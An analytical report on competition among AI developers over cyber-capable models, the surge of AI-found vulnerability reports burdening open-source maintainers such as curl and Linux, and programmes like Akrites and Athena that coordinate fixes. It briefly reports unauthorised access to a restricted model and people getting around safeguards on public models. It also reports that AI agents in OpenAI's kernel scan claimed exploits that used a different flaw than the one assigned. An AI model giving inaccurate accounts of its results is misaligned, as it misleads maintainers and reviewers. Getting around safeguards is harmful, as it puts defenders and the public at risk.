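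Cooperation is harder when rivals are close, because a small shortcut may be enough to take the lead. Anthropic described roughly this situation in June, when it expected many others to catch up within a year. But these companies compete again with every new model, and people cooperate more readily when they know they will face each other again. The reward for going first may also be small, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes.

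AI company employees have described their situation similarly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 of them had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The petition said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) refers more cautiously to developers that "wish, or claim to wish" to slow down. A company that would have gone ahead anyway also has reason to blame competition, and only an enforceable agreement would show which companies were sincere about wanting to slow down.

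Companies may also hold back without an agreement if they would lose enough in a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety work advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety work, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or avoid this risk by staying level with safety work.

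Pacing together is better for both companies if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety work as a fraction of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when the companies race level with each other. For example, suppose profits grow by 20% a year under racing and safety work moves at half of top speed. Profits would then grow by 10% a year under pacing, so racing together makes sense only if the risk of disaster is below 10% a year.

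Even when pacing would be better for both companies, each may still want to pull ahead of the other. In the model, both companies race when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do, and a shared programme could make the most difference in this range. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Sharing test results early would reduce that advantage.

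The model includes only the companies' own losses. If criminals used a cyber model to shut down a hospital, its developer would face some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but it would probably stay in business, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Cyber models are therefore nearer the low-risk range, where the companies race, unless the law or an agreement makes developers bear more of the harm.

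April 2026 is probably a weaker example of such a race than the timing suggests. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, and SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) called the model OpenAI's answer. But a week is very little time to adapt, test and launch a model, and OpenAI had been running its access programme since February. Most of the work probably came before Anthropic's announcement, though the rivalry may have influenced the date or the publicity.

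OpenAI also restricted its model, so this was not a race to the bottom, but the two companies disagreed about how many people should get access. Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, although only the highest tiers would get the new model. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In a joint programme, the two companies would have had to settle that disagreement before either could launch.

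Merging the competitors is the most thorough way to end a race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a single global development project, whose developers could divide their effort between progress and safety without worrying about being overtaken. It warns that the project could become very powerful compared with any one member country. A merger would also leave defenders with only one supplier.

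### Keeping defenders supplied

Adding a second supplier is the easiest way to gain robustness. Suppose outages, disputes or government orders make a model unavailable for 18 days a year. A defender who relies on it alone is without help 4.9% of the time. If a second supplier is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down 0.24% of the time, or less than one day a year. These figures are also illustrative, but they show how much a backup can help even when neither supplier is very reliable.

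Here too, a common cause would undo much of the benefit. If six of the 18 days of downtime came from something that stopped both models, such as a failure at a cloud company they both used, defenders would be without either model for more than six days a year. A government order can also be a common cause. The American order that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 applied only to those two models, so customers who also used OpenAI could still use its models. An order covering every American developer would have cut them off from both companies.

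A backup is also useful only if the defender can start using it immediately. Anthropic's two-week target for approving attack-testing teams is too slow for an emergency. A hospital or power company would need approval from both developers in advance, and its staff would need practice with both models. Customers can arrange this themselves, without any agreement between the developers, if they have the money and time. A joint programme could make it cheaper by letting one developer accept another's identity checks.

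### Finding more of the flaws

Two models should find more flaws than one. Suppose each finds 60% of the flaws in a program. If they find them independently, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, and together they find 84%. If they find exactly the same flaws, the total stays at 60%. In an intermediate case, where the second model finds 80% of the flaws the first found and 30% of those it missed, they find 72% together.

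The evidence on shared errors suggests that 84% is too optimistic, but that evidence comes from exam-style questions and does not measure how much two leading models' findings overlap when they search the same code. They may tend to find the same flaws, since some bugs are easy for any good model to spot and others are hard for all of them.

Shared errors should still do less damage in the search for software flaws than in a vote. In the test of Colombian law, the majority did worse than the best model, even though on 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 models was right. But nobody could tell which one without already knowing the answer. With software, a tester can often run the suspect code and see whether it breaks, which can confirm a flaw that only one model found.

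Discovery is therefore a stronger argument for using several models than for letting several companies vote. But a second model gives people more reports to sort through, because it brings its own false alarms and may report flaws the first model has already found. As long as maintainers fix only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, as in Anthropic's programme, finding more will mostly lengthen the queue. A second model would be more useful for checking patches or examining code that nobody has searched yet.

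### More members, more leaks

By the same arithmetic, adding members makes a leak more likely, because a single failure is enough. Suppose each organisation with access to a model has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. To keep the risk at 39% with 200 organisations, each would have to cut its yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.25%.

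Glasswing grew by about that much between April and June. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said that adding members made it more likely that the model would reach somebody who should not have it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He pointed out that even the first group probably gave thousands of people access. Organisations vary greatly in size and in how careful they are, so the number of people and systems with access is a better guide to the risk than the number of members.

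On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group of outsiders gained access to it through one of the company's suppliers, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* concluded that a restricted release does not work if its perimeter is insecure. The incident doesn't show that China already had access, although Lindner took it as a sign of that. It is also ambiguous evidence about whether adding members makes a release less secure. The outsiders came in through a supplier to the developer, not through a Glasswing member, so a shorter list of members might have made no difference. It does show that a developer's own contractors should be counted among the possible sources of a leak. Five developers working together would bring five sets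 of contractors, and if every contractor had access to every model, one careless supplier could expose all the models.

The damage from a leak depends on what gets out. A developer can close a stolen account but cannot take back leaked details of an unfixed flaw. A multi-vendor programme can therefore limit the danger by sharing as little as possible. Rivals can vote on a release after seeing test results, without access to the model, and can split up the code to be searched without telling each other every flaw they find.

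A leak can also take away access from people who did nothing wrong. Ferren writes that the American government reportedly acted against Anthropic's models in June because people had gained unauthorised access to restricted models and found ways around the safeguards on public ones. If one member's carelessness can lead to a suspension for all members, each new member makes leaks more likely and everyone's access less reliable.

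### Which failures shrink and which grow

Several developers can also correct one another's bias in choosing users. Suppose each of two companies wrongly turns away 10% of honest applicants. If they judge independently, only 1% of honest applicants who apply to both will be refused by both. But impostors also get a second chance. If each company wrongly admits 5% of them, nearly 10% of those who apply to both will be admitted by at least one. A shared blacklist would help to stop them, but a small hospital wrongly refused by one company would then be refused by the other too.

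The clearest benefit of a second developer is fewer interruptions, and defenders can get that benefit now without waiting for rivals to agree. Unfair refusals also become less common, as long as the companies judge applicants separately. More flaws are found, although not as many as the simple calculation suggests.

Every extra organisation makes leaks more likely, and impostors are more likely to get access when they can apply to several developers. The number of known but unfixed flaws also grows, unless the developers pay for repairs as well as searches. Mistaken releases become more likely too if each developer decides for itself. Voting on releases makes them less likely only if the companies judge reasonably independently and accept the result when they are outvoted.

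## Why does so much depend on open-source maintainers?

An AI developer that finds a flaw in an open-source project can patch its own copy, but everyone else stays exposed until the maintainers accept a fix and users install it. Some organizations that find flaws cannot patch even their own copies. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had contacted his company about flaws they had found with help from AI models but were not equipped to fix.

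Open-source projects typically come without guarantees, so their developers have no legal duty to fix flaws, according to Daniel Stenberg in *ignore the slop*. Stenberg founded curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions, and still leads the project almost thirty years later. He feels obliged to fix its flaws anyway, partly out of pride and partly because he and some colleagues sell support to companies that expect secure releases. For each report, he checks the claim, judges how serious it is, writes a patch, works out when the mistake entered the code, writes a public notice and discusses it with the finder and the rest of the team. AI tools help with some of these steps, but a human still approves every change to curl.

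### From junk reports to real ones

Until early 2026, curl's main problem was people using AI to write up flaws that did not exist and sending them to the project's bug bounty, a scheme that pays for valid findings. In January Stenberg announced that the bounty would end, and it closed on 1 February. In March the project reopened its form on the reporting site HackerOne, without payments. Nearly all the new reports still came from people using AI, but few described imaginary problems.

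Valid reports take longer to deal with than nonsense. By late spring curl was receiving more than one report a day, about double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg said 15 to 16% turned out to be vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. At those rates, curl's maintainers would confirm about five vulnerabilities a month and read 25 other reports to find them. Many of the 25 describe ordinary bugs worth fixing, but the maintainers still have to find time for them. On 12 June the project had 18 confirmed flaws waiting for publication, five more than a week earlier, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

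Few of these flaws are very dangerous. Stenberg's team has rated every curl vulnerability of the past few years low or medium, and last published a high-severity one in October 2023. But the maintainers had to check each report to know that. In Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, he apologised to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. He worked about 50 hours a week on curl before the increase, and he wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours.

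Anthropic's Mythos Preview added only a little to the curl team's workload. In May, someone with access to the model scanned curl and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team agreed with one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 further bugs, with few false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, since earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl. He acknowledged that those tools had already found the easier bugs. One scan of an unusually well-tested project is also a poor guide to what the model would find elsewhere.

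The increase in reports is easier to generalise from. Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed it, and people from 27, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they had. He called the poll unscientific, and people with full inboxes were probably more likely to answer. But the teams that gave numbers also described steep rises. OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, told Poireault in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70. According to TechSpot, reports to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, rose from two or three a week two years ago to five to ten a day in 2026.

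### When everyone finds the same flaw

Part of the kernel's extra load came from people reporting flaws that someone else had already reported. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained about this on 17 May in a message announcing a test version (Torvalds, 2026, *Linux 7.1-rc4*). He wrote that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were running the same tools over the same code. Members of the list spent their time forwarding messages or explaining that someone had fixed the problem weeks ago. Because the list was private, people sending reports could not see that others had already reported the same flaw.

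The Linux kernel developers changed their documentation to say that flaws found with AI are not secret and should generally be reported in public, instead of under the usual embargo. Torvalds has a good argument for this. If several people have found a flaw with ordinary tools, an attacker could find it the same way, and keeping the reports private mainly stops people from seeing that others have already reported it.

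The argument is weaker for a flaw found with a restricted model. Defenders who publish such a flaw before a fix exists give up part of the head start that gated release was meant to provide. But a finder rarely knows whether a weaker public model could have found the same flaw, so it is hard to write a rule that treats the two cases differently.

A simple calculation shows how much duplicate reports can matter. Suppose a project receives 70 reports a month, about as many as the messages OpenSSL gets, and its maintainers can handle 30 (an invented figure). The backlog would grow by 40 a month and reach 240 after six months. The table compares two ways of reducing the backlog.

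| Change | Reports a month | Capacity a month | Waiting after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 240 |
| Double the capacity | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Remove half the reports as duplicates | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 35 | 60 | 0 |

In this example, removing duplicates helps slightly more than doubling the number of maintainers, and is probably cheaper. Removing duplicates would help less if maintainers could recognise most of them at a glance.

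If nothing changes and the maintainers take reports in order, a report that arrives at the end of the sixth month waits eight months. Reports that arrive after the first ten weeks miss a 90-day disclosure deadline. Those that arrive after about three weeks miss the 30-day target that Anthropic plans to use for serious flaws from January 2027. In practice, maintainers would deal with the most serious reports first, but they have to read a report before they can trust its severity rating. Stenberg finds that AI tools, like human reporters, are still bad at judging severity.

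### OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI tested how many Linux kernel flaws a model could find in one run. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November. OpenAI was looking for flaws that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. These are less dangerous than flaws that work over the internet, because the attacker must already have some access to the machine.

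The fullest account of the run is Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). One group of AI agents, programs that use the model to carry out tasks, picked out the 7% of the kernel's code that was relevant to security and that ordinary users could reach. Within 12 hours, a second group had listed 2,308 possible flaws in that code. Further agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated test machine and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. The most promising of these led to 1,169 working exploits, which OpenAI grouped by cause into 948 distinct flaws. The run used $1,213,430 of credits, or about $1,280 per flaw.

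That price does not include human work. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had used an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to test. A maintainer who received one of those 20 reports could have fixed the wrong code and believed the problem solved. OpenAI added an automatic check for this, and its security researchers also review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. The scan and the human analysis together took ten days.

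By the end of those ten days, the kernel's developers had fixed 61 flaws of this type and were preparing patches for another 43, while people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more. Accounts differ on whether the 104 flaws with finished or pending patches were among the 948 that OpenAI found. Hackaday describes them as separate flaws that other contributors fixed while OpenAI was scanning. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* includes them in the 948 and takes them as a sign that not all of OpenAI's finds were new.

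If Hackaday is right, the maintainers had to deal with about 400 other flaws in the same ten days. If TechRadar is right and the 299 also belong to OpenAI's total, others may already have known of up to 43% of the flaws OpenAI paid to find.

The kernel community asked OpenAI to send the most serious flaws first. By early November OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches, with more to follow. Hackaday guessed that the patches were reasonable because Torvalds, who has a reputation for complaining loudly, had not complained. His silence is weak evidence, because most of the reports had only just arrived.

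Torvalds commented on AI-driven fixes in general on 8 November, and he was more hopeful than in May. He passed on a claim from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of the kernel that lets small programs run safely inside it, that BPF fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. As LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out, the announcement gave no numbers, and Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached this point. LinuxStans suggests that BPF had a head start because its developers had been using AI to review new code before accepting it, which catches some flaws before they can be reported. ITPro quoted the remark about fixes outpacing reports without mentioning that it concerned only BPF.

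The kernel also has far more people than most projects. Other well-staffed teams have handled large numbers of flaws too. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in one April release, and Chrome's found and fixed 1,072 in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Those figures suggest that a project with enough paid engineers can manage AI-found flaws, but they don't show that a project run by two volunteers in the evenings could do the same.

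### The wait after the fix

The Linux kernel flaw CVE-2026-98432 shows how long users can stay exposed after maintainers release a fix. Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, reported the flaw, which an attacker could use over the internet without logging in. It scores 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The kernel's developers needed to change only four lines of code, and they released the fix for the stable versions in mid-October. Hackaday reports that on 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used Linux distributions, still listed their systems as vulnerable and were working on updates.

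For about two weeks, anyone could study the fix while many users had no official update to install. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and noticed someone scanning the internet, apparently looking for this flaw. Red Hat had published firewall rules as a temporary defence, and Hackaday had not yet seen large-scale attacks.

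Paid engineers maintain both distributions, so a shortage of volunteers does not explain this delay. A distribution often uses an older version of the kernel, and its engineers have to adapt and test each fix before sending it to millions of machines. If kernel developers handle AI-found flaws in public from the start, distributors lose the preparation time that an embargo would give them.

Businesses that build their own products from open-source parts come after the distributors. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes a report that IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat published on 15 October. The report cites a study in which third-party flaws had a half-life of 358 days, which is the time it takes to fix half of them. If companies fix flaws at a steady rate, the share that remains after t days is 0.5^(t/358), or 94% after 30 days, 84% after 90 and 49% after a year.

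The 84% is less certain than it looks, because a half-life gives only one point on the curve and companies may not fix flaws at a steady rate. A company that fixed 40% of its flaws in the first month and then slowed down could still reach the halfway mark on day 358, but at most 60% would remain after 90 days. The study used software composition analysis, in which a program lists the open-source components in a product and compares them with a catalogue of known flaws. This method can count flaws in code that the product never runs, which a company may reasonably leave unfixed. Kumari does not name the study or say how many companies it covered.

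IBM and Red Hat also cite an average repair time of 54.81 days, from a separate study of serious flaws in applications and the interfaces that connect them. The two results can both be true, because companies may fix serious flaws faster, and the average may include only fixed flaws, while a half-life also accounts for those still open. IBM and Red Hat sell help with this problem through their Project Lightwell programme, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the slower figure.

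Installing a fix can cost far more than writing it. IBM and Red Hat considered a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that helps Java programs exchange data. They estimated that 285,000 business applications could be using a vulnerable version, and that fixing them one by one would take 5.7 million hours of work and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application. One maintainer might write the fix in a day, but thousands of companies would then repeat much the same work to install it.

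### What maintainers ask for and what they get

Stenberg mainly wants companies that use curl in their products to buy support contracts, so that the project can pay more developers. Many maintainers earn nothing from their work. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, half of the maintainers said they received too little or no pay, and 60% had quit or considered quitting. Kumari reports that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security practices, but the pay may not have caused the difference, since companies may prefer to fund projects that are already well run.

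In March 2026 seven companies, including the rivals Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave $12.5 million for open-source security. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that two of its security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, would manage the money. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, hoped to bring AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects. Split among 200,000 projects, the money would come to about $60 per project, so Alpha-Omega will have to concentrate it on fewer projects or spend it on tools that many can share. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, said grants alone would not solve the problem, but that OpenSSF could help overworked maintainers sort through AI-generated reports.

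Anthropic's Glasswing donations added $4 million in April. The usage credits it offered at the same time cost Anthropic less than their list price suggests. Maintainers can use the credits to write patches as well as to look for flaws, but not to pay their rent. OpenAI's kernel scan alone used credits worth about a tenth of the March grants.

Glasswing also promised maintainers free access to the model. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), who runs the Linux Foundation, called this the only way to get the model widely adopted. Stenberg accepted an offer of access and signed the contract, but then nothing happened for weeks. The organisers eventually offered to have someone else scan curl for him, which is how he got the May report. At the end of October curl joined OSS-Scanner, through which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and tells the maintainers what it finds.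 Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first message arrived on 5 November. OSS-Scanner saves maintainers from having to run the model themselves, but someone still has to check the results.

Maintainers also want reports to come with patches that work. In May Torvalds told people who use AI to find flaws to read the documentation, "create a patch too" and add something of their own to the AI's work. Kroah-Hartman was sceptical of AI-written patches at first but later told Zemlin that some were "pretty good". Stenberg finds that AI-written patches usually fix only part of the problem.

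Maintainers can receive too many patches, even when the patches are correct. A week after asking for patches, Torvalds announced that he would start rejecting unimportant fixes late in the release cycle. AI code review had prompted some of these fixes. He explained that every change carries some risk of breaking something else, in a message that Schestowitz (2026) reproduced in *Linux 7.1-rc5*. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that the late test versions were still unusually large by August, and that Torvalds was calling this the new normal. A patch therefore saves a maintainer work only if it fixes a flaw that matters and someone has tested it.

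Maintainers also ask for reports to come through one place. Curl's maintainers don't accept vulnerability reports by email because they can't keep track of them there. OpenAI has tried to make its reports easier to handle through Patch the Planet, a programme that works with partners to find flaws and get them fixed. One of the programme's workflows rejects false alarms and duplicates before reporting anything. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI in some capacity, spent a week on curl and gave its maintainers 22 issues. They had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the end of the following week.

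That sort of filtering works best on a developer's own findings. OpenAI cannot tell that one of its findings duplicates a private Anthropic report it has never seen. To catch such duplicates, the developers would have to send their findings to a shared contact, such as the Linux Foundation's Akrites programme.

Maintainers can also reduce their own load. The kernel's developers deleted a batch of old drivers and an obsolete telephone-line system that had contained dozens of known flaws. Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Afterwards, Stenberg called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

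A project with a worse security record would take a bigger risk by doing this, because a serious flaw could go unreported while attackers looked for it. Curl's break lasted 33 days, slightly longer than Anthropic's 30-day target.

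## How do shared programmes handle the flaws that AI models find?

Akrites is meant to catch duplicate reports from different companies by sending all their reports to one team. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June with members including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, banks, telecoms companies and security firms. Rival AI developers therefore share staff, money and procedures, but only for repairing software.

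Akrites adds a shared response team to the foundation's existing security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. The team handles individual flaws before they become public, according to Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026).

### One flaw's route through Akrites

A library that reads image files might have a flaw that lets a malicious image take over a program. Anthropic might find the flaw on Monday, and a bank might find it with an OpenAI model on Thursday. If they work separately, the two volunteers who maintain the library get two reports that describe the bug differently, perhaps with conflicting patches.

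Akrites plans to handle such a case in four steps: receiving the report, removing duplicates and checking the report, repairing the flaw, and synchronising disclosure. Francis Perron, who directs the response team, confirmed the steps in August on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security (Perron, 2026).

Both reports first enter a private platform that the Akrites team is building on VINCE, a system CERT/CC developed in 2020 for coordinating work on vulnerabilities. Outsiders apparently have to submit reports through a member, according to *Patching the Commons*, an unsigned comparison of four programmes. Its figures and claims come from the programmes' own material, and nobody has verified them independently. If it is right, a lone researcher who found the image flaw would still write to the volunteers directly, and Akrites could not prevent that duplicate report.

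Next, the team uses language models to match reports of the same flaw. Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of both OpenSSF and Akrites, had received thousands of reports by mid-August and estimated that 30% were duplicates. For the imaginary project with 70 reports a month and time for 30, removing 30% would leave 49. The backlog would still grow, but it would reach 114 after six months instead of 240.

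Checking the reports could help the volunteers much more. If only 16% of the 49 monthly reports were vulnerabilities, as at curl, the volunteers would get about eight a month. But someone at Akrites would have to read the other 41, so checking would move work from unpaid maintainers to engineers paid by their employers.

The team then prepares a patch. Perron wrote that Akrites would not normally send maintainers unprocessed findings and would "get a patch ready before any disclosure", but would also try to involve them early in developing fixes. Doing both may be hard. Two volunteers can deal with a tested patch faster than with a bare report, but they know the code and may see that the patch fixes only part of the problem. The later they hear about the problem, the more work the team may have to redo. Perron allowed for exceptions, and larger projects with their own security procedures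 would keep using them.

Finally, the library's maintainers publish the fix in their own project, and those involved release the details at an agreed time. Linux distributions may get the patch a few days earlier through an existing private list.

In their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' members promise to measure success by how many systems have the patch installed, a harder goal than publishing fixes. This is the right measure because some users wait a long time to install patches. But nobody has a list of every machine that runs an open-source library. Akrites could count installations at cooperating banks and power companies, though these probably update faster than a small business with no security staff.

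### Who sees an unfixed flaw?

Every report to Akrites starts at TLP:RED, the strictest level in a labelling scheme for sensitive information. Only the team assigned to the case can see it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. Each member must lend one to ten engineers, so 20 members would supply 20 to 200 people, most of whom would never see most flaws because cases are kept separate.

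However, these engineers come from companies that use the same software. An engineer who learned about the image flaw could quietly warn colleagues to protect their own servers. The label forbids this, but an outsider would find it difficult to detect.

Accounts also differ on whether some users will get fixes early. *Patching the Commons* says that all users are treated equally and everything stays secret until a single disclosure date. ITmedia's *「AIによる攻撃からOSSを守れ」ビッグテックや金融、通信企業が取り組むAkritesプロジェクトとは* reports that Akrites intends to finish installing fixes at critical infrastructure operators before it publishes. The Linux Foundation's announcement fits either account, because it promises to support these operators "before vulnerable systems can be targeted".

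An early fix could protect a hospital before attackers can study the patch, but it also means telling more people about the flaw. If 200 operators each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given flaw, the chance that at least one did would be 18%. A leak would leave everyone outside the group exposed without a patch.

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, argued that flaws are not secret if language models can find them, and that treating them as secret might only delay the fixes. The Linux kernel's developers take much the same view in their new reporting rules. Someone replying to Corbet suggested that his point applies mainly to flaws that are easy to find, and that finding the rest will take more than access to a strong model.

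Robinson's estimate of duplicates gives a rough idea of how many flaws Corbet's argument covers. Out of 1,000 reports, 300 would be duplicates and 700 would describe different flaws. If no flaw was reported more than twice, 300 of the 700, or 43%, would have had two finders. If the duplicates were instead concentrated on flaws reported five times each, only 75, or 11%, would have had more than one finder. So secrecy may be nearly useless for a sizeable minority of flaws but still useful for many of the others. Akrites could therefore shorten the embargo whenever two members independently report the same flaw.

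### Who pays and who decides?

Members' fees and benefits depend on whether they join as an Associate, General or Premier member. Alpha-Omega provides seed money. Akrites plans to publish the code of its platform so that other groups can run their own.

Open-source projects have little formal power. According to *Patching the Commons*, they can join only in the Associate tier, at the discretion of Akrites' governing board, and have no role in governance. A maintainer's main power is to reject a patch, which Akrites promises to respect by making repairs "on maintainers' terms". Maintainers cannot vote on who gets early warnings or how the team ranks the flaws. At least one group of maintainers does have an organisation to represent it, because the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, is a founding member. Its chief executive, Rebecca Rumbul, said at the launch that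 security processes had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted for too long.

### After the planned opening

Robinson expected the platform to open in September. In August the team still had only a first draft of its tools, and experts from the member companies were about to try to break into it. There appears to be no public confirmation that the platform opened, or any public count of the flaws it has handled. The evidence about Akrites so far is a description of how it should work and a pre-launch estimate of duplicates.

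The silence could be justified. A database of unfixed flaws in the world's most important software would be valuable to any spy agency, so the team would be right to delay opening until the database was secure. Even if Akrites opened on time, a flaw it received in late September under a 90-day embargo might stay secret until late December.

A programme can still publish totals while keeping the details of each flaw secret. Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, posts a running count. By late August the programme had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, and people had confirmed 1,357 of them. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466, and another 213 fixes were waiting for a decision.

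That is 23% of the bugs reported, nearly twice the share that maintainers have fixed in Anthropic's open-source programme. The comparison somewhat favours Patch the Planet, because projects apply to join and OpenAI and Trail of Bits choose among them, so the maintainers involved are more likely to respond. Still, it suggests that sending patches with reports can get many more flaws fixed, even without a coalition of rivals.

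### Lightwell and Athena put customers first

IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell about a month before Akrites, with a reported $5 billion and 20,000 engineers. By October they had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in basic Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That count comes from the company, and there is no total of flaws found to compare it with. The $5 billion and 20,000 engineers probably describe what IBM and Red Hat could use for the project over several years, since 20,000 engineers cannot have been working full time on 400 fixes.

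Lightwell mainly serves Red Hat's business customers, and IBM and Red Hat decide what it does. Its basic product gives subscribers a stream of checked and digitally signed software packages. Premium customers can report a flaw in the exact version they use. Red Hat then decides how serious the flaw is, adapts a fix to that version, discusses it with the original project, builds the package and sends it to the customer.

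This solves a problem that Akrites may leave unsolved. A bank may run a five-year-old version of the image library because the latest one would break its other software. The volunteers fix only the latest version, so the bank needs someone to backport the fix (rewrite it for the old code). The volunteers have little reason to do that for free, and Akrites has promised fixes only for the latest version of abandoned projects.

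Subscribers may also get protection before the public does, according to *Patching the Commons*. That would leave other users exposed to anyone who studied the subscribers' fix. Red Hat coordinates with the original project before building the package, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which should shorten the gap. But customers may still receive a fix before the project publishes one.

Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, launched the Athena coalition in mid-June. The coalition had more than two dozen founding members, including BNY, JPMorganChase, Cisco and Cloudflare, according to InfoQ (2026). Chainguard runs it, and members submit the flaws they find. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, wants a fix in place before anyone announces the flaw, Arghire reported for SecurityWeek.

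If the image flaw went to Athena, Chainguard would build a fix under embargo. Security companies in the coalition, called cyber partners, would receive details of the flaw and could block malicious images in their customers' networks before the patch was ready. Each partner must state which kinds of attack it can stop and how much notice it needs. Staff check this by hand, and software then sends the partner only the flaws it can help with. Chainguard also lists consulting firms that help members install fixes before disclosure.

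Athena also deals with flaws that maintainers fixed without realising they affected security. These flaws often have no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue, so the scanning programs many companies rely on do not warn users of older versions. Athena publishes a machine-readable record of each flaw for those programs to use.

By early July, about three weeks after the launch, Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, according to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*. Processing a flaw does not mean fixing it, and *Patching the Commons* counted only 2,000 patches when the total stood at about 20,000. Chainguard's statistics are also rough, since its post gives the share of flaws in packages more than five years old as 7% in one place and 11% in another.

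Members get the repaired software first, through a product that Chainguard sells. Athena then passes the flaw to Akrites, whose team is supposed to get the fix into the original project. Chainguard's sensible reason for this is that no single vendor should control a fix that everyone needs. It estimates that only about 6% of the findings from one large programme, which it doesn't name, have reached the original projects. Even with good coordination, it expects to reach at most half of the projects.

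### OSERA and Gold Eagle

Much less is clear about the other two programmes. Poireault reported that the Fintech Open Source Foundation, a Linux Foundation forum for the financial sector, set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) in June. Banks can already use Lightwell or join Athena, so OSERA's value to them will depend on whether it offers something different.

The White House announced the American government's programme, Gold Eagle, in July. It is meant to create a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws and arranges fixes for open-source software and American critical infrastructure companies. The Treasury, the Department of Defense and the cybersecurity agency CISA are expected to take part, along with private companies. The government can bring in operators that would ignore an email from a volunteer. But some people who find flaws, especially outside the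 United States, may not want to report them to a system that includes the Department of Defense, because armed forces also use unfixed flaws in attacks.

| Programme | Who decides | Who gets fixes first | Do fixes go upstream? | Is access paid for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | A governing board under the Linux Foundation | Everyone at once, or infrastructure operators early (accounts differ) | Yes, this is its main purpose | Members pay, and the public gets fixes free |
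| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Subscribers | Red Hat coordinates with the project, but customers' versions are the priority | Yes |
| Athena | Chainguard | Members and security partners | Later, through Akrites | Yes, for the early repaired software |
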